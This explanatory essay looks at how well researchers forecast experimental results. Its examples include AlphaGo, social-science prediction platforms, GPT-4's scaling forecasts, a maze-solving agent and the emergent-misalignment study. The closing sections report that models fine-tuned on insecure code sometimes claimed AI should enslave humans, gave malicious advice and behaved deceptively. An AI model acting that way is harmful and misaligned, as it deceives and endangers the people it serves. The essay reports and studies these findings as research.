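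The result was fairly simple to forecast because the players had agreed to complete all five games, which left only six possible scores, and nobody could dispute which one had occurred. None of these forecasts covers how AlphaGo would play. Someone could have correctly predicted 4–1 and still given a fifth-line shoulder hit almost no chance. It was also possible to expect strange moves but think they would lose AlphaGo the match.

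A question about style would have needed more careful wording. For example, organisers could have asked whether a professional commentator would call one of AlphaGo's moves a mistake during a game that AlphaGo went on to win. They could have checked the answer against the broadcasts, and someone who had studied the October games might have given "yes" a high probability.

### What a computed baseline gains and loses

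A computed baseline is a probability calculated by a model rather than stated by a person. DeepMind had stopped changing AlphaGo's code before the match, so the policy network would have given move 37 the same probability the day before the game and the day after, if anyone had supplied the position. Hindsight bias could affect which move someone looks up, but not its probability. The network also gives probabilities for every turn, including the dull ones that people forget. The legal moves are a complete list of possible outcomes, so no "something else" category is needed, and nobody has to judge which outcome occurred.

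The probability is only as reliable as the model that produced it. The network learned from amateur games, but the commentators were comparing the move with professional play. Its estimates may also have been inaccurate for very rare moves, since training mainly rewards predicting common ones well. Researchers could check this by counting how often people played the moves it gave a probability of about one in 10,000.

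Even a perfect model of human play would miss some surprises. AlphaGo Zero, a later version, learned without any human games. Silver recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that during 40 days of training it began to discover the same corner patterns that human players use. Designers might have been astonished to see it rediscover patterns from centuries of human play, but a model of human play would give these patterns a high probability and therefore a low surprisal.

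Many training runs have no human baseline. DeepMind could build one for Go because it had records of millions of moves people had made under the same rules. OpenAI had no comparable archive of people playing its version of hide-and-seek. Even with one, it could have learned only what people do in that world, not what the designers thought their agents would learn.

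## How well researchers forecast social-science experiments

Learning what people expect of a result requires asking them before they see it, and social scientists now do this routinely. On the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that opened in 2020, researchers describe a study and collect forecasts of its results. By mid-2026 it had gathered 76,313 predictions about 150 studies. Researchers can use such records to check who forecasts results well and whether confident forecasters are more accurate than hesitant ones.

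### Comparing a result with the forecast instead of with zero

In a 1949 review of a large study of American soldiers, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld listed several findings that were the opposite of the real ones, each with a plausible explanation. One was that men from the countryside were usually in better spirits than men from cities because they were more used to hardship. He then told readers that the findings were reversed, and that they would have called the true ones obvious too, as Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* recounts.

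Seventy years later, the economists DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt argued in *Predict science to improve science* (2019) that researchers should systematically collect predictions of their results. They expected this to help people interpret results, reduce the bias against null results, and improve forecasts and experimental designs.

A null result is an estimated effect too close to zero for the researchers to rule out that there was no effect at all. Journals are reluctant to publish such results because they seem to contain no news. But a null result is news if everyone expected a large effect. Suppose that experts predict, on average, that a job-training programme will raise employment by 10 percentage points. The experiment finds a rise of 1 point, with a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's random error) of 2 points. The result can then be compared with either starting point:

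distance from zero = (1 − 0) / 2 = 0.5 standard errors

distance from the forecast = (1 − 10) / 2 = −4.5 standard errors

The first figure is unremarkable. If the true effect were 10 points, fewer than one in 100,000 experiments would produce an estimate as far off as the second. But a programme that raised employment by exactly 10 points would easily pass the usual test, even though the experts had already expected that result.

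In *Predicting Social Science Results*, Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025) applied this comparison to 104 published papers that had collected forecasts, coding more than 3,000 outcomes from them. Results differed significantly from the average forecast more often than from zero. This supports using forecasts to identify surprising results, but it also suggests that a prediction of no effect was often more accurate than the average forecast.

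The average forecast can also hide disagreement. If every expert predicts 10 points, a result of 1 point surprises them all. If half predict 0 and half predict 20, the average is still 10, but half of them are nearly right. In her talk *Forecasting Research Results*, Vivalt says the platform's founders therefore want forecasters to give whole distributions as well as best guesses. Calculating excess surprise requires a distribution.

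### How the platform collects forecasts

On the Social Science Prediction Platform, researchers write a survey that takes 5 to 15 minutes and choose whom to ask, usually professors and graduate students but sometimes policymakers or the public. Forecasters can't see one another's answers, whereas people betting in a prediction market can see from the price what others believe. The platform also pays a panel of regular forecasters so that studies don't go unanswered. McKenzie and Miguel, in *How can you use the Social Science Prediction Platform for development papers?*, reported in early 2025 that the median completed project had 79 forecasts.

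The platform time-stamps the forecasts and records when the researchers gain access to them. According to Vivalt, researchers who want help with their design need to see the forecasts before the experiment, while those who want to show that they didn't adjust their analysis to produce a surprise should wait until the analysis is finished. The *Journal of Development Economics* encourages authors whose registered reports it has accepted to post a survey before outcome data are available, according to a Social Science Prediction Platform newsletter.

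A project McKenzie worked on tested three ways of reducing irregular migration from The Gambia, and the effects were smaller than experts had predicted. But migration had fallen sharply even without the interventions, after a change of government, new European asylum laws and the pandemic, and local experts still believed it was much higher than it was. McKenzie and Miguel acknowledge that nobody had asked in advance how many people would migrate without any intervention. A programme can't prevent journeys that nobody was going to make, so a forecaster who is wrong about that number may be wrong about the effect without having misjudged the intervention.

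Evans and colleagues warn that researchers who commission forecasts may benefit from inaccurate ones if they hope to report a surprising result. A researcher can encourage inaccurate forecasts by leaving a relevant detail out of the study's description. A team that asks outsiders to forecast its own training run would have the same incentive.

### What 208 experts predicted about a keyboard task

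The most detailed study of such forecasts, *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016), began with a deliberately dull experiment. It recruited 9,861 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each person had ten minutes to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately and scored a point for every pair. Everyone received $1 for taking part, but the instructions came in 18 versions, or treatments, that differed in essentially one paragraph. Some offered a bonus, such as 1 cent or 10 cents per 100 points. Others delayed the bonus, gave money to charity, or used a psychological motivator such as comparison with other workers. About 550 people took part in each treatment, enough to estimate its average score precisely.

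DellaVigna and Pope then invited 314 academics who worked on behavioural economics or related subjects to forecast the scores, and 208 gave complete answers. The experts read the instructions and could try the task. After seeing the average scores for three treatments (no bonus, 1 cent and 10 cents), they used a slider to predict the other fifteen. Five experts chosen at random would each receive $1,000 minus a penalty based on the squared error of their forecasts, so giving an honest estimate of each average maximised an expert's expected payment.

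DellaVigna and Pope ran the experiment before collecting the forecasts so that they could show the experts the three benchmark scores. They arranged not to see the other results until the experts had answered, and in the meantime a research assistant ran a script that monitored the data. A forecast made after an experiment can therefore be as good a record of expectations as one made before it, if neither the forecasters nor the people briefing them have seen the results being forecast.

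The experts' average forecasts were accurate as a group. They had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual scores and missed by about 5% on average. They missed by more than 200 points in only one treatment, which offered very low pay. The typical individual was much less accurate. The average forecast beat 96% of the experts who contributed to it because it did reasonably well throughout. On a typical treatment, 37% of the experts beat it, but they were different people each time.

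DellaVigna and Pope explain the pattern with a model in which each forecast contains several errors. One is common to everyone who forecasts a particular treatment, perhaps because they have all misread the same literature. The others belong to the individual, such as a tendency to guess too high on every treatment, or plain noise. Averaging reduces the individual errors but not the common one. If the errors are roughly normal, the typical error of an average of N forecasts should follow

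error² ≈ common² + individual² / N

The published errors for one expert (169 points) and for all 208 (93 points) imply that the experts share a common error of about 92 points and that each has an individual error of about 141. These two values predict the errors for groups of other sizes, which DellaVigna and Pope also measured.

| Forecasts averaged | Measured error (points) | Error from the formula (points) |
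|---|---|---|
| 1 | 169 | 169 (used to fit the formula) |
| 5 | 114 | 112 |
| 20 | 99 | 98 |
| 208 | 93 | 93 (used to fit the formula) |

Asking five experts provides most of the benefit of asking many, and asking more than twenty adds almost nothing. Asking a thousand would still leave an error of about 92 points, because they would all make the same mistake.

### Rank, citations and field made no difference

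If some experts are much better forecasters than others, it might be enough to find one of them. DellaVigna and Pope found that the usual signs of expertise did not identify the more accurate forecasters. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and PhD students were at least as accurate as either. Experts with more citations did slightly worse. Behavioural economists had no clear advantage over other economists, even though the experiment was about their subject. Experts who had written a paper on a treatment's topic did not forecast that treatment more accurately, and the data rule out an improvement of more than about 5% of the typical error. Experts who had used Mechanical Turk for research did no better than those who hadn't.

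The experts did not foresee this. When asked how accurate various groups would be, they expected the fifteen most-cited participants to do better than the rest and PhD students to do worse.

All 208 experts were specialists who already knew a great deal, so these comparisons don't show that knowledge is useless. DellaVigna and Pope also surveyed 147 PhD students, 158 undergraduates, 160 business students and 762 online workers. Undergraduates were somewhat less accurate than the experts, and business students were clearly less accurate. Online workers were the least accurate, with an average error more than 50% larger than the experts'.

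The online workers' main fault was consistently guessing too low, but they ranked the treatments well. Individuals in every group did about equally well at ranking, with a typical correlation of 0.4 between predicted and actual order. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged the forecasts within each group, the online workers' ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual order, and the experts' had 0.83. This result is less secure than the others because DellaVigna and Pope did not preregister rank order as a measure of accuracy. They added it after seminar audiences suggested it.

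A short track record identified good forecasters better than any credential. One of the fifteen treatments paid 4 cents per 100 points, and a forecaster could work out a good answer from the scores for 1 cent and 10 cents. Forecasters who did well on that question also did better on the others, and this was especially true of the online workers. DellaVigna and Pope used accuracy on that question, confidence, and time spent on the survey to pick out the most promising fifth of the online workers. This group's average forecast was off by 73 points, an error more than a fifth lower than that of the experts' average forecast.

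### One hundred projects

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) covers a much broader range of research than the single key-pressing experiment. It analyses all 100 projects that researchers posted on the platform from 2020 to 2024. These contained 1,482 key questions and drew 53,298 forecasts from more than 4,700 people. Results were available for 66 projects, which had received about 34,000 of the forecasts.

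Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast predicted well which effects would be larger. The overestimate could be bigger than these projects suggest if researchers are slower to report disappointing results, because the other 34 projects would then include more disappointing results.

*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) also found that behavioural scientists were too optimistic about interventions and about how often published psychology findings would hold up. To correct for such optimism, DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts toward a more realistic value and giving more weight to people who have been accurate before. Researchers who overestimate an effect may recruit too few people to detect it. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance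 level, they need about 390 people in each of two groups, and four times as many if the true effect is half as large.

The larger study's findings on expertise match those of the earlier one. Academics were more accurate than non-academics, but knowing the particular field did not help. A panel of motivated regulars was more accurate than other forecasters, though making many forecasts did not always go with higher accuracy. Forecasters who were accurate on one study also tended to be accurate on others, so a past record again helped to identify good forecasters.

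The studies disagree about whether more confident forecasters are more accurate. In the keyboard experiment, each forecaster estimated how many of their fifteen answers would fall within 100 points of the truth. The experts expected about six, which was about right. Students and online workers who expected more correct answers had smaller errors, but among the experts this link was not statistically significant. Across the 100 projects, more confident people were less accurate. Vivalt (2025) wrote on Bluesky that this differs from most earlier research and attributed it to overconfident forecasters. The results may differ because the keyboard forecasters were estimating something quite specific and could see three real scores. Either way, it is unsafe to give a forecast extra weight just because the forecaster is confident.

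DellaVigna and Vivalt also collected forecasts of their own findings. In a survey called *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results*, which closed in August 2025, they asked people to predict what the 100 projects would show about forecasters. They published the answer that November.

Expertise mattered more in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists forecasts*, in which teams of social scientists made monthly predictions of social trends for a year. On average they did no better than simple statistical models or the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. But scientists with expertise in the trend they were predicting were more accurate than those without it, as were teams that used simpler models and relied on earlier data. Expertise may have helped with trends and not with experiments because specialists may know how to interpret a trend's history, while a new experiment often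 has none.

The evidence for averaging forecasts is more consistent. *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds* reports that individual experts were right 65% of the time about which of two policies would have the larger effect, while the average forecasts of groups of thirty were right 86% of the time. Averaging ten experts' forecasts was enough for most of that improvement.

### Surprising findings and failed replications

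When a finding surprises experts, they may have something to learn, or the finding may be wrong. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published evidence for the second possibility after repeating 100 studies. Ninety-seven of the original studies had reported a statistically significant effect, but only about 36% of the repeats did. Findings that raters considered more surprising were less likely to replicate. The raters already knew the published results when they judged surprise, so their ratings did not measure what anyone had expected beforehand.

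Later projects asked people to forecast the results of replications. Evans and colleagues report a correlation of 0.54 between prediction-market prices and whether a finding replicated, and 0.47 for average survey answers. These correlations are moderate, so forecasters can tell roughly which findings are unlikely to replicate but are wrong about many individual cases.

Bayes' rule explains why surprising findings should fail more often. Suppose that an experiment detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time. If experts gave the effect a 50% chance of being real, and were right to, a positive result raises the chance to

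(0.50 × 0.80) / (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.05) = 94%

If they gave it a 10% chance, the same result raises that chance to only 64%. They have changed their minds more about the second finding, which is also far more likely to be false.

A recording of a simulated agent riding on a box is strong evidence that the agent did so, however unlikely people thought it was. The behaviour may still not be typical of training runs, and a low forecast is a good reason to run more seeds before saying that it is.

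### Effects on a scale and strategies that nobody listed

Nearly all of these forecasts concern a number on a known scale. In one study that Evans and colleagues use as an example, researchers handed in "lost" wallets containing different amounts of money and recorded how many people contacted the owner. Economists predicted the results beforehand.

| Money in the wallet | Economists' average prediction | Actual return rate |
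|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 39% |
| $13 | 69% | 57% |
| $94 | 66% | 66% |

The economists did not predict that people would return wallets more often when the wallets held more money. Their forecasts were still easy to score, with errors of 30, 12 and 0 percentage points. Because a return rate must be between 0% and 100%, the economists did not have to imagine the actual result to make a forecast that could be compared with it.

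The keyboard study narrowed the scale further. Scores could range from 0 to about 3,500, but the slider ran only from 1,000 to 2,500, and the research assistant had checked that the actual results all fell well inside that range. This limited how wrong the experts could be and gave them a hint about where the answers lay. Researchers can't narrow the options for learned behaviour in the same way without giving away the strategy, as listing "seekers ride on boxes" would have done in hide-and-seek.

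Another difference is that there is no agreed distance between two behaviours, such as building a fort and trapping the seekers in a corner, whereas a forecast of 1,900 points is closer to a result of 2,000 than a forecast of 1,500 is. Forecasters therefore have to spread probability over a list of outcomes, which changes the effect of averaging. Suppose nine designers give "something else" a 2% chance and a tenth, who has noticed something odd in the physics code, gives it 40%. The average is 5.8%. If the agents do something unlisted, the surprisal is 4.1 bits for the average forecast, 5.6 for each of the nine and 1.3 for the tenth. The average does better than the typical designer but hides the one forecast that was worth acting on. Recording the individual forecasts would preserve it.

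Designers who built a simulator together probably also share more of their errors than the 208 experts did. Those experts worked at many institutions and had no part in the experiment, yet averaging their forecasts could not remove the error they had in common. Five forecasts from outsiders could therefore help more than another five from the same office. The finding that specialists in a field had no advantage gives some reason to expect that outsiders could compete with designers, but it is weak evidence, because the experts in the keyboard study could read everything the workers read and could try the task. Outsiders who see only a page about a simulator are at a much greater disadvantage.

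Some questions about training runs have answers on a scale, and the social-science results apply more directly to these. Forecasters could predict how many games hiders will need before they lock the ramps, or what share of ten seeds will end with a fort. They could also rank several settings. For example, someone might have predicted that hide-and-seek agents would learn ramp defence sooner with larger batches, but been wrong by a factor of ten about the number of games. If people judge training runs as they judged the keyboard treatments, their rankings will be better than their absolute numbers, and recording only their numerical forecasts will understate what they know.

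## AI studies that recorded predictions before results were known

AI researchers only occasionally record forecasts of their own experiments, and they do so at different stages of the work. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on two measures while the language model was still training. A researcher working with much smaller models committed predictions to a public repository before training them. Another team already had findings about a trained agent when it published a questionnaire, but had not yet revealed them. A team studying misbehaving language models got its results first, then surveyed colleagues who had not seen them. Researchers who write their questions later know more about the answers, which affects what their records can show.

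### GPT-4's loss and coding score

Training a very large language model costs too much for developers to try many settings at full size. OpenAI therefore wanted a training process that behaved predictably at every size, so that it could use small models to predict what a large one would do. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts the company made this way.

One was a forecast of the model's loss. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its loss is the average surprisal of the tokens that actually come next. OpenAI was therefore forecasting how much a body of text would surprise GPT-4, which is different from how much GPT-4 would surprise OpenAI. The forecast came from the curve

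L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is the amount of computation spent on training and L is the final loss. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as C grows, while c is the loss that no amount of computation would remove. OpenAI fitted the curve to smaller models, none of which had used more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and extended it to GPT-4. It did this shortly after the run began, without using any partial results. The test text was OpenAI's own internal code, which was not in the training data. According to the company, the curve predicted the final loss with high accuracy.

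The other forecast was for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that, over a suitable set of problems, the average logarithm of the pass rate roughly followed

−(average log pass rate) = αC⁻ᵏ

where α and k are positive constants. Suppose that the left-hand side is 4 for a model with a millionth of GPT-4's computation and 2 for a model with a thousandth. Multiplying the computation by a thousand has halved it, so the forecast for GPT-4 is 1. In natural logarithms, these values correspond to typical pass rates of about 2%, 14% and 37%. Someone who looked only at the pass rates might think the models had suddenly learned to program, though the curve underneath is smooth.

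OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its forecasts of GPT-4's performance before training ended, using only information available before training began. OpenAI describes the forecasts for the third-easiest group as very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

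The system's designers made these forecasts on a numerical scale, like the social scientists' forecasts of test scores and return rates, and they seem to have been good. They can't be turned into a measure of surprise, because OpenAI gave single values without a range. If the loss had come out 2% above the curve, a reader would not know whether OpenAI had expected an error that large. OpenAI also judged its own forecasts, and its report doesn't cite a dated public copy of them.

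The method also cannot predict when a larger model will acquire an ability that smaller models lack entirely, because there is no trend to extend. OpenAI restricted the method to problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once, given enough attempts, because it could not estimate pass rates close to zero.

GPT-4 reversed a clear trend on a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected tasks with this pattern. The model reads about someone who took a bet and has to say whether taking it was the right decision, given the odds. In the prompt's worked examples, good bets win and bad bets lose, but in the test question a good bet loses or a bad bet wins, so a model that judges the decision by the outcome gets it wrong. OpenAI presents the reversal as evidence that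 some capabilities are still hard to predict. It doesn't report a registered forecast for the task, so the reversal shows that simple extrapolation would have failed, but not what anyone at OpenAI had expected.

A blogger outside OpenAI had predicted that GPT-4 would have a loss of 1.87 per word. OpenAI published the model's loss only on its internal code, so the blogger couldn't check this prediction directly. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT-4* instead estimates a loss of about 1.85 from the model's score of 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. This is close to the prediction, but the estimate depends on a relationship between loss and MMLU scores that the blogger had fitted earlier, so an error in that relationship would undermine the check.

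Later research helps explain why OpenAI's success in predicting loss did not carry over to every test. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice results to the probability models assign to wrong answers. Suppose a model assigns the right answer a probability of 30%. It chooses correctly if the other 70% is divided evenly among three wrong answers, at about 23% each, but incorrectly if one of them gets 40%. A forecaster who knows only how the probability of the right answer will grow can't tell which will happen.

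Some developers now forecast in two steps, as Meta did for its Llama 3 models in 2024. They predict the probability of the correct answer from the amount of computation, then use an S-shaped curve to convert that probability into a test score. This works for only some tasks. A 2025 reanalysis of 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. Other researchers have shown that simpler tests could have predicted how well GPT-4 performs as an agent, but its scores were already public, so this supports their method without showing that anyone foresaw the scores.

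### Two failed predictions about small transformers

In May 2026, a researcher working with small transformers recorded predictions before generating or downloading the data for the experiments. The predictions concerned the models' internal representations rather than their behavior. Other researchers had earlier trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that they could work out the state of the board from the model's internal activity, although it had never been shown a board. The 2026 researcher investigated when this happens, hypothesizing that a model represents a feature internally if and only if it needs that feature to predict the next token.

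To test this, the researcher trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts the feature from the model's internal activity. The researcher then ran the probe on an untrained copy of the model. The gap between the probe's accuracy on the two models shows how much of the information came from training.

The first test used paths through 100,000 small mazes. Predicting the next step requires the current position and the destination, but not the starting cell. The researcher therefore predicted that a probe for the starting cell would score at most 0.10 higher on the trained model than on the untrained one, and committed this prediction to a public repository on 27 May. The prediction failed because the probe scored 0.20 on the trained model and 0.05 on the untrained one, a gap of 0.152 before rounding.

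The researcher then proposed a weaker hypothesis. Because transformers can copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, a feature that appears directly in the input might persist whether or not the model needs it. The researcher called this "carry-through" and tested it on records of requests to a NASA web server in 1995. The researcher predicted a gap of at least 0.10 for the size category of the first request in a session, which appears in the input, and a gap below 0.10 for the number of large responses so far, which has to be worked out from several entries. These predictions were added to the repository on 31 May.

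| Feature | Prediction | Measured gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting cell of the maze | No more than 0.10 | 0.152 | Wrong |
| Size of the first web request | At least 0.10 | 0.168 | Right |
| Number of large responses so far | Below 0.10 | 0.291, or 0.220 after a correction | Wrong |

The first and last rows are the two failures mentioned in the title of the researcher's write-up. Because the predictions were on record, the researcher could not present carry-through as the original idea, which would have been easy to do in a paper written afterwards. The outcomes also depended heavily on the direction of each prediction, since a gap of 0.152 counts as a failure and a gap of 0.168, nearly the same size, counts as a success.

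The correction in the last row was not planned. The count of large responses tends to rise during a session, so a probe might have been detecting position in the session instead of the count. The researcher thought of this after seeing the result, and removing the effect of position reduced the gap from 0.291 to 0.220. The verdict stayed the same, but if the corrected gap had been 0.09, the researcher would have had to choose between two verdicts already knowing which one favoured the hypothesis.

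The predictions didn't include probabilities, so nobody can measure in bits how surprising the failures were. The researcher did give the carry-through idea about a 40% chance of surviving the next serious attempt to refute it, but only after both tests.

Committing a file of predictions to a repository takes a few minutes, and the write-up suggests that the field would improve noticeably if a tenth of papers did it. A commit does not fully prove when the predictions were recorded, because the repository software takes the date from the user's own computer. A prediction platform or another outside service that issues its own time stamp would make the date harder to dispute.

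### A questionnaire about a maze-solving agent

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, did ask for probabilities in another maze experiment, though only after training. The questionnaire he posted in 2023 was about a neural network that other researchers had trained to find cheese. The agent always started in the bottom-left corner. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in a five-by-five area at the top right, and the agent got a reward of +10 for reaching it. By the end of training, it reached the cheese reliably.

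During training, an agent that had learned to look for cheese would have behaved much like one that had learned to head for the top-right corner. To tell them apart, Turner's team put the cheese in other parts of the maze. The team had finished its first experiments before posting the questionnaire, and each member had recorded predictions along the way. Turner promised to publish the results whatever they showed, and asked readers not to treat the team's decision to share its work as evidence that its methods had succeeded.

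Two open questions were about behaviour: what the agent would do when the cheese was elsewhere, and which maze features would most affect whether it reached the cheese. Dozens of other questions required probabilities as answers, mostly about the network's internals and how easily the team could edit them.

| Question | One reader | Another reader |
|---|---|---|
| What will the agent do when the cheese is elsewhere? | Go to the top right, unless the cheese is within about five squares | Go to the cheese within some distance that depends on direction, and otherwise to the top right |
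| What will affect whether it reaches the cheese? | Mainly straight-line distance; maze size matters only through distance | Maze size "definitely"; nearby branches and dead ends perhaps |
| Can a simple probe halfway through the network locate the cheese with over 70% accuracy? | 60% | 70% |
| Will the team conclude that the agent combines a cheese-seeking policy with a corner-seeking one? | 65% | Declined to give a number |

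Both readers predicted a mixture of the two goals, with the choice between them depending on distance. The second reader declined the last question because it asked what the team would conclude, and replied, "conclude what you want". The objection is reasonable because a forecaster would have to predict both the network's behavior and how the people who wrote the question would judge it.

Some of the predictions would be hard to score. For one item, readers predicted how often, at certain junctions in the maze, the agent's most probable action would also be the one its own value estimate rated highest. They gave the probability that this would happen at least 25% of the time, at least 50%, at least 75%, and so on. The first reader answered 30%, 45%, 20%, 4% and 1%. These answers are impossible if taken literally, because anything that happens at least half the time also happens at least a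 quarter of the time. They add up to 100%, so the reader had probably treated the options as separate bands. The probability of agreement at least half the time would then be 70% (45 + 20 + 4 + 1), not 45%. On another item with the same layout, though, the same reader had explicitly chosen the cumulative interpretation.

The second reader gave a probability of 0.001% that the team could easily retrain the agent into a "pure cheese-agent" with less than a tenth of the original computation. If the team had reported success, the surprisal would have been 16.6 bits, more than for AlphaGo's move 37 under the model of human play. But the reader was defining "pure" strictly, reasoning that someone could always design a stranger maze that would confuse the retrained agent, however well it did. A team that counted an agent as "pure" if it reached the cheese in 95% of ordinary mazes would have been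 judging a different question.

The team later reported that the network pursues several goals depending on context, and that editing some of its internal channels can partly redirect it. On the questionnaire, the first reader had given 10% to a single goal, 40% to several goals that depend on context, and 50% to "something else weirder". If the team's finding counts as the second option, the surprisal is 1.32 bits. The forecast's entropy, which is the surprisal the reader should have expected, was 1.36 bits, so the excess surprise is about −0.04 bits.

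One reason to be cautious about that figure is that the reader had already talked to the team about its results, and said so in the reply. Another is that the team wrote both the option and the conclusion that matched it, and someone else judging the same network might have chosen "weirder".

### A survey that mixed real results with invented ones

The study of emergent misalignment began as a by-product of other work. Jan Betley and his colleagues had fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. The team wanted to know whether the models could report what they had learned. In a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Emergent Misalignment*, Betley recalls that they also asked the models whether they were aligned with human values. The models gave themselves much lower scores than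 they had before fine-tuning, so the team decided to check whether the scores were accurate.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley et al., 2026) reports that models trained to write insecure code sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or behaved deceptively when asked questions unrelated to code. The effect did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. It did appear when the team trained models on lists of numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The team released a preprint in February 2025, and *Nature* published the paper the following year.

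Before releasing the preprint, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. Owain Evans, a co-author, described the method on social media. Respondents read a long list that mixed the real results with other plausible experiments and outcomes, and judged how surprising each would be. Evans wrote that overall, respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

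The survey proved useful when the preprint came out. A commenter objected that a model trained to undermine people in one area would naturally do so in others. Evans replied that researchers surveyed beforehand had not expected this. The commenter accepted that but disagreed with the researchers. Without the survey, the two could only have compared their impressions of what the field believed.

Mowshowitz argues that most people who said "of course" misdescribed what they had expected beforehand. Hindsight bias makes that plausible, but the survey can't establish it, because those people may not have taken part. Some of them may have expected the result without writing it down.

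The survey's reliability depends partly on its size, but Evans doesn't give the number of respondents or their average ratings in these comments. He later called it "a little survey" in an interview with 80,000 Hours. If 80% of respondents found a result surprising, the standard error would be about 13 percentage points with ten respondents and 4 points with a hundred. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up paper by other researchers, nevertheless cites the survey as evidence of an "alarming gap" in understanding of model alignment. Support for that conclusion also depends on how respondents rated the invented results. If, for example, they gave the real results 4.2 out of 5 for surprise and the invented ones 4.1, they might have found almost everything on the list odd.

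Ratings of surprise also can't be converted into bits. One respondent might call anything below 20% "highly surprising", while another might use the phrase only for outcomes below 1%. The most surprising details, such as the praise of Hitler, were also the most specific. Respondents should have found them less likely than broad misalignment, just as time-wasting at a particular corner flag is less likely than time-wasting in general.

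A survey about this result also has to state how often the models give misaligned answers, because a researcher might be astonished to hear that such models often turn against people, but not that they do so in 3% of answers. The team used another language model to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and counted coherent answers below 30 as misaligned. Besides its eight main questions, it used 48 preregistered ones to show that the effect was not confined to questions chosen while the experiment was being developed. One of *Nature*'s referees noted that, apart from GPT-4o, the models gave misaligned answers to around 3% or less of the preregistered questions. The team replied that the newer GPT-4.1 did so much more often. A commenter on the forum version of *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* complained that its headline results relied on hand-picked questions.

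### Whether anyone had predicted it

Betley and colleagues write in their supplement that, to their knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory or argument that would have led anyone to expect it. Both statements rest on what the team had come across, and a single overlooked forum post could disprove them. The survey supports the weaker claim that the researchers surveyed did not expect the result.

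A few people said they had partly foreseen the result. Mowshowitz quotes Colin Fraser, who said he had predicted it and was surprised anyway. Fraser had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. Another commenter had long thought that chatbots draw on the characters in their training text, so this kind of misalignment did not surprise him, but he was surprised that insecure code alone could produce so much of it. Others pointed to the "Waluigi effect", an informal idea that training a model to play a good character makes the opposite character easier to bring out.

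The two main referees also disagreed about how surprising the result was, in reviews that *Nature* published under the title *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. One found it very surprising that a model would go from insecure code to hatred of people. The other first called the finding original and "an unexpected generalisation effect", but argued in a second report that it was not surprising. Earlier research had shown that a single pattern of internal activity controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, so this referee thought a narrow set of examples could plausibly remove refusals everywhere.

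Betley and colleagues replied that refusals were irrelevant. A model that has stopped refusing will help a user who asks for something harmful, whereas their models gave harmful answers to harmless questions. They had tested both kinds of model and found that the two behaved differently. This is a strong reply to the argument about refusals, but it doesn't show how surprising the result was. Neither referee had made a forecast, and the second referee's view changed between two reports, both written after the results were known.

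A critic in an online discussion made the most sweeping objection, saying that of course training would generalise in "a ton of crazy ways" that its designers did not want. Five years earlier, the critic would have expected results of this kind, though not this particular one. Someone replied that the details were still informative, because the models behaved like cartoon villains instead of being misaligned in an alien and unreadable way. The critic thought this missed the point that people can barely predict how training will generalise.

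The two positions are compatible because the critic had expected a broad class of failures, while the survey covered particular results. The survey doesn't show whether the field expected the broad class. A broad expectation deserves some credit, but less than a specific one.

Some people responded to the preprint by forecasting what would happen next. Mowshowitz suggested trying the experiment on a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, and reported that the chatbot Claude gave this an 85% chance of working. Betley and colleagues later found misalignment in base models, but they had to pose their questions as code templates for the models to complete. The second referee objected that this format was too close to the training examples for the result to count. The surprisal under Claude's forecast is 0.23 bits if the result counts and 2.74 bits if the forecast is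 judged to have failed.

Another commenter, known as Janus, expected stronger models to show stronger effects, but gave no probability. Betley and colleagues later found more misalignment in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o, and almost none in the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which also fits the prediction. Follow-up work on three families of open models found an exception in one of them, Google's Gemma.

### Who wrote the questions, and what they knew

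The timing of a forecast matters partly because of what the forecasters know, and partly because of what the people asking the questions know.

| Study | When forecasters answered | What the question-writers knew | Form of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | During training | Results from much smaller models | Single values without a range |
| Small transformers | Before training | Results from earlier experiments | Above or below a threshold |
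| Maze agent | After training and the first experiments | The team's first findings | Descriptions and probabilities |
| Emergent misalignment | After the results, before publication | The results | Ratings of surprise |

A survey held after an experiment can still protect its respondents from hindsight, as in the keyboard experiment. But DellaVigna and Pope had arranged not to see the results their experts were forecasting, while Betley's team already knew which findings it hoped would surprise others.

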